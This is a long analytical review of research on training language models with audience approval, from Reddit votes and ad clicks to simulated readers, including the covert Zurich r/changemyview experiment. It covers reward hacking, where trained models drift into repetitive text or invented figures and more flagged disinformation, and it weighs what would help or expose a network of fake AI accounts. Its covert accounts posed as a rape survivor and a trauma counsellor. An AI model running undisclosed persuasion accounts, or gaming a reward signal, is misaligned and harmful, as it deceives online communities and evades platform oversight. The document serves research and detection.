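For this test, the pool of older replies mixed those with higher and lower votes, unlabeled, so the method could measure only what was normal in each community. In r/askhistorians, that worked nearly as well as knowing the votes. In r/asksocialscience and r/askculinary, votes added 15 or 16 points. Part of what a vote-trained model learns may be what a normal answer looks like in a given community. A model could still learn that part if a platform hid its scores, but it would lose the rest of the signal.

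Typicality was more accurate when the winning comment had a larger lead in votes (the correlation across the seven subreddits was 0.48). Narrow wins may owe more to chance, or they may reflect real disagreement among readers.

The researchers then trained writing models for eating disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language discussions of armed conflict on the social network VK. Three language models judged the output for relevance and authenticity. The new method beat plain fine-tuning on the same communities' text in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons. The paper's text gives 58.8% for the Reddit community, but its results table gives 53.8%, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The new method beat a model with no community training in 72% to 81% of comparisons.

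The pattern suggests that most of the improvement came from exposure to the community's text, and that a preference signal added a little more. Models judged the output, and Gerard and Volkova found that these judgments broadly agreed with those of human experts on 200 examples. As in the other studies, the communities never voted on the output.

### What votes mix together

Reddit records that someone upvoted a comment, but not why. The reader may have found it useful or funny, or agreed with it. Some readers upvote a comment partly because many others already have.

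Which of these reasons count as noise depends on what the trainer wants. Someone building a helpful assistant would want to filter out jokes and flattery, while someone seeking upvotes would keep them because they win votes. Timing, position on the page and earlier votes are noise for both, since the model can't reproduce them through its choice of words.

Scott and Roberts built two kinds of reward model from about 400,000 Reddit comments. One used only the conversation and classified 70.8% of comments correctly. The other also used metadata such as the comment's subreddit, time and author. The second was better at predicting scores, but writing models trained with it did worse on the researchers' tests of social understanding, which covered humour and sentiment. This is likely because a reward model that can predict a high score from the author or the hour learns less about the words.

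Herding is harder to remove because it is built into the scores. The Stanford team points out that Reddit shows scores publicly and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the totals differ from what independent voters would have produced. For comments, the larger distortion may come from early downvotes, as Glenski and Weninger's experiment suggested. Some decent comments therefore end up at the bottom of a thread because an early reader downvoted them. A trainer who uses low scores to find bad examples will teach the model to avoid writing comments like these.

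Random errors like these also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong because of luck. A perfect judge of the community's taste would then match only 80% of the labels, and a model that matched 65% would be right about the community's taste 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Nobody knows the real error rate, and it probably varies between subreddits. The correction would be little help to someone running fake accounts, since the same luck would affect the votes on their own comments.

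Votes also depend on whether a community agrees with a comment. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the same two comments receiving very different votes in a liberal subreddit and a conservative one, and they list echo chambers among the risks of their method. A model that learns both communities' votes learns to tell each what it already believes. That would help an account fit in, but not move a community towards a view it dislikes.

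Votes are also a weak guide to the truth. In Scott and Roberts's tests, factual accuracy fell after every version of the training, even when the writing model had never seen any Reddit text, so they conclude that the reward itself is the problem. The Stanford team likewise cautions that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one. A confident mistake may not hurt an account in a casual subreddit, but in one full of specialists it invites attention that a fake account would want to avoid.

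Communities also differ in what they upvote. According to the Stanford team, a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as one about cars. Training on many subreddits works better, as long as the target is among them. Goyal and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 communities together and 0.74 when trained on each one separately. A fake account network would therefore benefit more from data from the communities it meant to join than from a general-purpose "Reddit voice".

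These studies tested their models on comments from the same period as the training data. The Stanford team divided its data by post, and Kumar and colleagues set aside a random sample of threads. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on earlier comments and test on later ones. A fake account would need to predict future votes in a community whose jokes and arguments have changed since the training data ended. None of these experiments measured how quickly accuracy declines over time.

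## Does training on audience response produce text people prefer?

A model that can tell which comment won more votes can't necessarily write one that wins votes. To test whether it can, researchers need to have a model trained on audience response write something new, then measure how readers react. Companies with large audiences have run such tests on adverts, emails and chatbot replies. Other researchers have used language models in place of readers, which costs far less but leaves open whether real people would prefer the same text.

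### Adverts on Facebook

Meta ran the largest of these tests on a tool that rewords adverts, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). An advertiser writes a text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

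The tool's first models learned by imitating sample rewrites. Jiang and colleagues trained a replacement, AdLlama, using older ads for which people had written several versions. They paired versions that had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in their main text. In each pair, the version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as preferred. Every version had at least 2,000 views. They trained a reward model on about 7 million of these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that scored higher on the reward model.

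The live trial ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or the newest imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for differences such as past performance, Jiang and colleagues found that AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Their standard error implies a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

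Because the trial compared two language models, it can't show whether AdLlama wrote better ads than people do. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, which gave the delivery system more versions to choose from. Clicks could have risen for that reason even if the average text was no better. Still, the extra variations are a sign of approval, since advertisers decide which suggestions to use.

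### Why a weak judge was good enough

Meta's reward model picked the better-performing ad in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen, a lower accuracy than that of the reward models trained on Reddit votes. Luck probably accounts for some of its mistakes. If two ads had long-run click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and got 2,000 views each, the better one would finish ahead only about 64% of the time, so more than a third of such pairs would be mislabeled. More views would make the labels more reliable.

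Training on the scores of a judge that is often wrong about individual ads can still improve a writer's ads, as long as the features the judge favours draw more clicks on average. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Reddit comments, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the judge's scores and real appeal. Choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts would then improve the text by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average, too little to notice in a single ad. But an ad shown 100,000 times gets 200 more clicks at a 3.3% click rate than at 3.1%, and such gains add up for a platform that runs huge numbers of ads.

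### Emails and chat characters

Two years before Meta published its trial, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, found that readers could respond worse to a chatbot's writing than to users' own words. Its notification emails each featured one user's post and used the post's first few words as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested subject lines by ChatGPT against these. ChatGPT's lines reduced the number of sessions on the site by 6.5%, or by 2.8% when the prompt told it to take its wording from the post. In one case, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" drew only 56% as many clicks as the post's opening words, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get".

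Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model on clicks, with about 67% accuracy, and used it to choose between ChatGPT's line and the original for each post. Sessions rose 1% above the level with the original lines alone. Fine-tuning the writing model brought no clear gain, and most of the lines it produced were identical to the originals. This is the only one of these live tests that compared a model's writing with the words of ordinary users, though it used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is long out of date. The users' words did better until the reward model was used to reject the weaker machine-written lines.

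Meta has since repeated the cycle of training and testing over 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new models beat the baseline in seven-day tests on randomly chosen users. The largest increases were 8.8% in the company's measure of the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its measure of depth.

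However, Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They tried predicting whether someone would keep chatting, react with a heart or a thumbs-up, or send written feedback, but they used only the predictions for continued chatting and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Someone training on Reddit votes alone would have only the noisier signal. The later models also followed instructions much better, and image generation added to engagement, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning what users liked.

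### Training on simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of 20 fictional characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. For each article, the model in training wrote two posts, and each character wrote its thoughts and then chose the post it would "like".

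El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps whichever of two posts most characters chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to produce similar text. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each character thought of both posts. If several characters find a post dull because it lacks detail, the model can learn why the post lost as well as the result.

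For social media posts, the two models improved by different amounts and changed in different ways:

| Model and training | Wins against its untrained self | Posts flagged as disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% |
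| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary describes Qwen's best result as a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure means that Qwen's win rate was 7.5 percentage points above an even split. The second is a rise from roughly 17 flagged posts to 49 across 1,024 articles. The summary leaves out Llama's posts, which became more popular with the characters while the share of flagged posts fell, though that share was still higher than Qwen's after training.

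The test for disinformation was also narrow. Another model, GPT-4o, flagged any number or statistic that was not in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. The test would flag a correct figure from another source and miss a false claim that contained no number.

The paper's two examples of its simulated readers are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with invented people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, but the results for disinformation changed. The share of Qwen's posts flagged as disinformation rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback but fell to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's share fell with both methods. Populist language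 in campaign statements was a more consistent side effect, increasing with both audiences.

The gains in popularity also depended on which model did the writing. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the social media posts, text feedback left it one point below an even split with the fictional characters and two points above with the invented people.

Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches, not the social media posts. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. This is the paper's best evidence that a model trained on simulated readers can write text that real readers prefer. But only 38 people made those choices, judging pitches for 49 products, and El and Zou's statistical test treats every choice as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

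### Do simulated readers share real readers' taste?

GPT-4o-mini, which simulated El and Zou's audience, has done poorly at predicting what social media users do. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave models popular tweets from 2020 about COVID-19 vaccines and had them predict whether a particular user had reposted the tweet, quoted it with a comment or written a separate post on the subject. GPT-4o-mini was right 42% of the time when it had information from the user's profile, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

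The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 53%. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on users' actual choices, reached 57%. Choosing between two posts is a different task, and this study covered only one topic, but its results are a reason to be cautious about treating GPT-4o-mini as a stand-in for the public.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested something closer to what El and Zou's characters did. They used experiments in which the news site Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a small model picked the one that had drawn more clicks 53.7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, did so 72.1% of the time. After training on actual clicks, the small model reached 86.5%.

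The untrained small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, but these drew fewer clicks. A writing model trained to score well with it would probably have learned to write more of them and lost readers.

Jung and An also tested their model only on headlines newer than the training headlines, a check missing from the Reddit studies. What the model had learned about readers was still useful months later. But their test was easier than Meta's, because each test pair had the clearest difference in clicks of any in its experiment, while Meta's ad pairs could include near-ties decided by luck. Some kinds of behaviour were also hard to predict from text. None of Jung and An's methods that used text alone predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance.

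Training a simulated reader on real behaviour makes its predictions more accurate, but they remain rough. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, used viewing histories from a short-video platform to predict whether a given person would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a video. Training raised their simulator's average accuracy across the five actions from 67% to 70%, and its accuracy for likes from 60% to 68%.

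The team examined 200 of the simulator's errors and attributed 48% to chance or to circumstances the data did not record. More data of the same kind would not remove those errors. The team also used the simulator to train a second model to recommend books, films and local businesses. That model chose among existing items and wrote no text, and the team did not test it on live users.

In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted models to rewrite posts to get more reposts. They tested the results without real readers, using a program trained on past reposts to simulate how posts spread from follower to follower and estimate the number of reposts. A higher estimate might mean that a rewritten post was more appealing, or only that the program overestimated its reposts.

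### When the score stops tracking taste

A language model trained to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so its score keeps rising after the text has stopped improving. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Selecting drafts by a judge's scores can raise the scores much more than the drafts' real appeal. Suppose a judge as weak as Meta's, with a correlation of 0.22 between its scores and real appeal, scores 100 drafts. On average, the top-scoring draft will score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean but be only about 0.55 standard deviations more appealing, so most of the apparent gain is error. This is a mild case because it assumes that the judge scores unusual drafts as reliably as ordinary ones.

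Jiang and colleagues saw this in their ads. Training reliably raised the reward model's scores, but after a certain point the text became repetitive or irrelevant. They trained the writer to maximise this quantity:

reward − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

As in direct preference optimisation, β keeps the ad-writing model close to the original model, while α sets a penalty that counters its tendency to write longer and longer ads. The penalties did not fully stop the text from deteriorating, so the team still had to use a second reward model and some human ratings to look for an earlier version of the model from before the decline.

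Nextdoor may have had the same problem. Choosing the best of five ChatGPT subject lines raised the reward model's scores by 42% over a single line, but the extra drafts showed no clear benefit in a live test. Zeng and colleagues suspected random noise in that test, so it is weak evidence. At Meta, templated replies, which repeat the same phrase or pattern across conversations, were common enough that Nie and colleagues had annotators check for them throughout the project.

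Over-optimisation can also make text less truthful. El and Zou's instructions to their simulated social media users mention two posts but not the news article behind them, so the simulated users had no easy way to penalise an invented number that made a post more striking. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise it, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

Formulaic writing would lose votes for a network of fake accounts and could also expose it. Fifty accounts that used the same over-trained model would write alike, and a regular who had seen the same opening three times might start looking at profiles. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, studied two writing tasks and found that training on human preferences improved the quality of the text. The training also tended to make the text longer, more repetitive and easier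 for detection programs to identify. An operator who trained a model heavily for approval might therefore make the accounts easier to find.

### From adverts to comment threads

The live tests make the second premise plausible, but discussion threads lack much of what made Meta's training worthwhile. Facebook can show an ad thousands of times and favour the versions that do well. A comment appears once, in one thread, and most comments get no votes. An account that posted five versions of the same reply to see which did best would look strange.

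A network could still accumulate small gains across many comments. Fifty accounts posting ten comments a day each would post about 15,000 a month. If those comments would otherwise average five points each and training raised scores by 6.7%, the network would gain about 5,000 points.

The operator would find it much harder to tell whether the training had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 3.1% to 3.3%, an advertiser needs about 120,000 views of each version, which a large campaign can collect quickly. Comment scores vary more than clicks because a few comments receive most of the votes. If the standard deviation of the scores were three times their average, the operator would need about 31,000 comments each from the trained and untrained models. Posting them would take all fifty accounts about four months, and the community's taste could change in that time.

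Votes have one advantage over clicks as a training signal. People often click on a headline out of curiosity and then dislike what they find, whereas they can read a whole comment before they upvote it. Training on votes is therefore less likely to reward teasing openings that disappoint the reader.

But people who read a comment can also reply to it. In one of El and Zou's sales examples, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In an online shop, that detail might help sell the case. In a subreddit for owners of the watch, someone who has the case can say what it is really made of, and later readers will see the correction below the comment.

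## Field experiments with automated accounts on Reddit

Only live experiments can test the third premise, that the gains from training carry over to real communities. Few exist, partly because a realistic one involves deceiving people. The experiment that came closest to testing training on votes took place on r/changemyview. AI-written comments there changed minds far more often than the average human comment, but the model trained on the community's approval did worse than models without that training.

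### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview. Users there award deltas to comments that change their minds, and every direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the poster's view. The researchers have stayed anonymous but described the work in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

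The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them:

- **Generic:** the models received only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's history.
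- **Community aligned:** a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on older comments that had earned deltas, wrote the reply.

The first two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In all three conditions, another language model chose the best of several drafts, and a researcher checked the chosen draft for harmful content before it was posted.

More than half of the posts later disappeared, which left 478 to analyse. The team also compared each condition with individual users who had made at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and classed as experts those who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

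| Source of the comments | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Regular users it beat | Experts it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Trained on approved comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

Personalisation made no clear difference, which is consistent with the sceptics' doubts about tailored messages. The approval-trained model earned deltas at more than three times the human rate, but about half the rate of the other models.

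The team did not give the size of each group. If the groups were about equal, the generic, personalised and approval-trained comments earned roughly 27, 29 and 14 deltas. The most important result for vote training therefore depends on a difference of about a dozen deltas. On the same assumption, the generic models led the approval-trained one by 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about half a point to 15 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be small.

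### Why training on approval may have hurt

One possible reason is that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human comments, even successful ones, lowered its performance towards the human level. Human users' comments rarely earned deltas, while those written by off-the-shelf models earned them about one time in six.

The team also relied on imitation, the simplest kind of vote training, which leaves out the comments that got fewer votes. Kumar and colleagues found that training on pairs of comments produced better results, as judged by GPT-4, but nobody has reported testing that method live on Reddit.

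*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the experiment's comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources, 65% claimed personal experience and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. In earlier research on human replies in the same subreddit, most comments made no claim to authority, and agreement was about as common as disagreement. If heavy use of evidence won the deltas, a model that learned to write more like the subreddit's members might have lost that advantage, because it would have used less evidence.

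That explanation is hard to check because the archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed also took their figures for humans from other threads, so some of the difference could come from the choice of topics.

The choice of models, rather than the training on approval, may explain the difference. The generic condition drew its drafts from three models, while the approval-trained condition used only one. Claude or Llama may have written most of the winning drafts, or three models may have given the judge a more varied set to choose from. Comparing the fine-tuned GPT-4o with ordinary GPT-4o would have settled this, but the team did not report that comparison.

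The choice of training examples could also have caused the problem. Users can award a delta to any comment, including one deep in a conversation. In the team's example, a discussion of teachers' pay, one commenter earned a delta with a first reply, and another earned one only with a second reply, after the poster had responded. Later replies are poor examples for training a model to write first replies, and the team did not say whether it left them out of the training data. Some of the examples may also have won deltas because the poster was easy to persuade.

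The published results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. They are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on approved comments automatically improves a model's performance, but they don't show that better training methods would fail.

### How much the delta rates can show

The human baseline includes every direct reply, however hasty, which makes it easier to beat. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, and a researcher had looked at each one. However, the baseline also favours people, because a direct reply gets credit for any delta awarded later in the conversation it started. The team skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and did not say whether it applied the same filter to the human comments. The comparison with experienced users is therefore more informative than the claim that AI was "three to six times" as persuasive as people.

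Deleted posts are a bigger problem for comparing the three conditions than for comparing the accounts with humans. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if people delete their posts for reasons related to the replies. A poster annoyed by a personalised comment might remove the whole discussion. Even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced a delta, about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

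Speed doesn't seem to explain the results, although early comments have an advantage on Reddit. The team found much the same pattern after adjusting for how soon after the post each comment appeared. Human review could have improved the results if the reviewer also rejected weak comments, but its stated purpose was to stop harmful ones, and the team did not say how many comments were rejected.

The team used deltas, not upvotes, to train the model and measure its success, which is the largest limitation for the question of upvotes. On most subreddits a comment can collect upvotes by agreeing with everyone, but the rules of r/changemyview forbid agreement in a direct reply. The same training method might work better or worse where fitting in matters more than winning an argument, but this experiment didn't test this.

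People who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, so the delta rates are also a poor guide to persuasion elsewhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The chats were private, unlike comment threads, but a fake account slipping opinions into a cooking subreddit is probably closer to the quiet chatbot than to a debate someone has requested.

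Newer models argue better than those the Zurich team used. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Much of the advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match an AI limited to human typing speeds and message lengths. Reddit commenters can take their time, so some of that advantage would disappear in a thread. Still, better off-the-shelf models weaken the case for training one on a subreddit's old comments.

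### Karma, suspicion and account removals

The Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 comment karma, so readers tolerated their comments and often liked them. Little more can be concluded from the total, because the team did not publish karma figures for similar human accounts or break down the votes by condition. The fine-tuned model might have done worse on deltas and better on upvotes, which would be the most relevant result for vote training.

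According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because users may have thought that accusing someone publicly would break the subreddit's Rule 3. When the moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that the rule didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Users who suspected a bot at other times could have ignored the comment or reported it privately, and the researchers wouldn't have known.

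The team tried to launch 34 accounts, and Reddit's systems shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, Ho reported. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other users, but its owner can still log in and read the forum. The other 13 accounts lasted until after the researchers disclosed the experiment.

Reddit banned 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), but nobody outside the company knows how it detected them. The banned accounts had little time to build a reputation, so the bans can't show whether approval protects an account. The other 13 may have survived because of their karma, or because Reddit examines new accounts more closely than established ones. There is no published breakdown of the bans by condition, so it is unclear whether writing style played a part.

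Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, as saying the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Lee also said that Reddit had not known about the experiment until it was over. Apparently the company caught more than half of the accounts without recognising them as one operation, or at least without tracing the rest. The remaining accounts gave Reddit little activity to detect, since together they posted only about one in 500 of the subreddit's daily comments.

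### Reconciling the published figures

Reports of the experiment give different totals, mostly because they count different things. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments. A copy of 404 Media's reporting in the AI Incident Database gives the exact figure, 1,783, and the researchers' claim of over 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas.

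| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 34 accounts | All those the team tried to launch |
| 33 accounts | Those with comments in the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied |
| 13 accounts | Those still active when the team contacted the moderators |
| 1,783 comments | The total for the whole experiment, which some reports round to 1,700 |
| 1,532 comments | The comments in the released archive |
| 1,061 posts | Posts the accounts had replied to, according to the extended abstract |
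| 478 posts | Those that remained after deletions, used to calculate delta rates |

The archive covers 1,515 threads, more than the 1,061 posts reported in the abstract. The team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, which may account for much of the difference, and the archive also includes comments from outside r/changemyview. About 250 comments are missing from the archive, and nobody has explained why.

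The delta rates differ because they cover different sets of comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments (7.7%), alongside success rates of 17% and 18%. The 7.7% rate combines all three conditions and includes comments on posts that later disappeared, while the higher rates cover only the generic and personalised comments on surviving posts. The figures of 20,000 upvotes and 10,000 karma can both be right, because karma also reflects downvotes.

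### The ethics dispute

The subreddit bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. The accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The CMV Mod Team also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without returning to the ethics committee. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know about an experiment, that manipulators would not ask for consent either, and that the subject was important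 enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but such advice isn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. The moderators opposed publication, arguing that it would encourage more experiments on unwilling communities and that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the subreddit. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

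### When bots give the approval

In the Zurich experiment, people gave approval to undisclosed AI accounts. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. They had automated accounts give out Reddit awards, which appear as badges on a post or comment. The same software ran all the accounts, but some looked like ordinary people and others announced that they were bots.

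Each award came with a private message that praised the recipient's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the recipient had won a lottery. Combining two kinds of account with these four messages gave eight treatments, and a ninth group received nothing. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments from 12 advice and general-knowledge subreddits to these nine groups. All the writers were fairly inexperienced users. The main analysis compared their activity in the 12 hours after the award with their activity in the week before.

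The awards did not make people post more, and recipients of a lottery award from a declared bot posted less than the group that got nothing and wrote in a less positive tone. When an account that appeared human praised someone's morals, that person's later contributions received more votes. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct their statistics for the large number of comparisons but reported uncorrected results, and they acknowledge that the increase in votes after moral praise disappears under a stricter test.

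The harm from lottery awards may also be due to chance. The researchers measured nine aspects of users' posts and the response to them, so the eight treatments allow 72 comparisons with the untreated group. If awards had no effect, three or four of those comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers report four. This estimate is rough because the nine measures overlap, but it is a good reason not to conclude that awards from bots discourage people.

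There is better evidence that people respond differently to different givers. Many recipients thanked an apparent human by message, but few replied to a declared bot. Recipients also replied less often to an apparent human who mentioned a lottery than to one who praised their reasoning or morals. The praise was automatic and unrelated to what the recipient had written, so an account could use a generic compliment to start a friendly private conversation.

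A network of fake accounts might therefore make contacts by giving other users approval, provided that the accounts pass as human, but this would not obviously make those users more active or more popular. But the experiment tested only single awards to strangers, so it can't rule out a stronger effect from an account that someone has talked to for months. An earlier Reddit experiment by Burtch and colleagues, which used anonymous awards and a sample about three times as large, did find that awards encouraged people to contribute. Oda and colleagues suggest that Reddit's later changes to its award system may have made the badges mean less.

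The researchers had also considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to accompany each award, but dropped the idea because it proved extremely difficult to get varied, specific comments that people would believe a human had written. Most were generic and repetitive. The Zurich accounts succeeded with comments, but an argument about teachers' pay gives a model much more to discuss than a compliment to a stranger does. Newer models may do better. Although the awards came without comments, Reddit shadow-banned two of the apparently human award accounts six months into the experiment. It left the others alone.

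## What has been found on real platforms

Researchers and companies have found plenty of AI-written text on real platforms, along with several networks of undisclosed AI accounts. Nobody has shown that any network of fake accounts outside research was trained on votes. The Zurich accounts are the only ones known to have posted comments written by a model trained on a community's approval.

AI-written text, undisclosed AI accounts and models trained on votes are easy to confuse, and each requires different evidence. A detector can suggest that a machine wrote a comment, but the comment may come from an honest account whose owner asked a chatbot to tidy it up. Investigators need evidence about the account to show that software runs it. Even then, the software may be an ordinary chatbot that nobody has trained on votes. To show that the model learned from votes, investigators also need evidence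 about training that took place off the platform.

### How much text on Reddit comes from AI

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for AI-written text in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. Because detectors are less reliable on short texts, they dropped comments of fewer than 250 tokens (very roughly 190 words), which left 9 million of 38 million comments. They flagged a comment only if their detector gave at least a 99% probability that it was machine-written.

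| Type of community | Share of comments examined | Share of all flagged comments | Highest share flagged in one subreddit in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18% | 30% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50% | 27% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16% | 21% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 7% | 18% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
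| Casual chat | 9% | 5% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

La Cava and colleagues conclude that discussion communities used AI least, perhaps because people go there to give their own opinions. The monthly peaks support this, but discussion communities supplied 16% of all comments and 21% of the flagged ones, so their overall rate was slightly above average.

The paper gives no overall percentage, but the detector must have flagged fewer than 1% of the long comments, because no discussion subreddit had more than 1.28% of its comments flagged in any month and these subreddits produced about a fifth of all flagged comments. The true share is probably higher, since lowering the cutoff from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate.

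The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the least convincing. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. The researchers read some of these and found repetitive text with little punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. But teenagers repeatedly pasting the same joke could produce the same pattern, because detectors of this kind flag predictable wording.

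Other estimates vary with the method and the date. Sun and colleagues, cited by La Cava and colleagues, estimated that AI wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. On the open web, about one in four pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). That figure is two years newer and includes human-written pages that a chatbot edited, so the gap between Reddit and the rest of the web is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

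### Who posts it and how it scores

About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments. After the first wave of adoption, roughly a fifth of these users' comments were flagged. This looks more like people sometimes using a chatbot than fully automated accounts, although such accounts would produce the same pattern if the detector missed most AI comments.

La Cava and colleagues also compared the votes on comments flagged as AI-generated with those on unflagged comments from the same subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in 26 of 102 comparisons, and in 25 of those the flagged comments tended to score higher. Ten of the 25 were in r/relationship_advice. In a typical one of these ten months, a randomly chosen flagged comment would outscore a randomly chosen unflagged one about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. The exception among the 26 was r/worldnews in June 2023, where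 unflagged comments tended to score higher.

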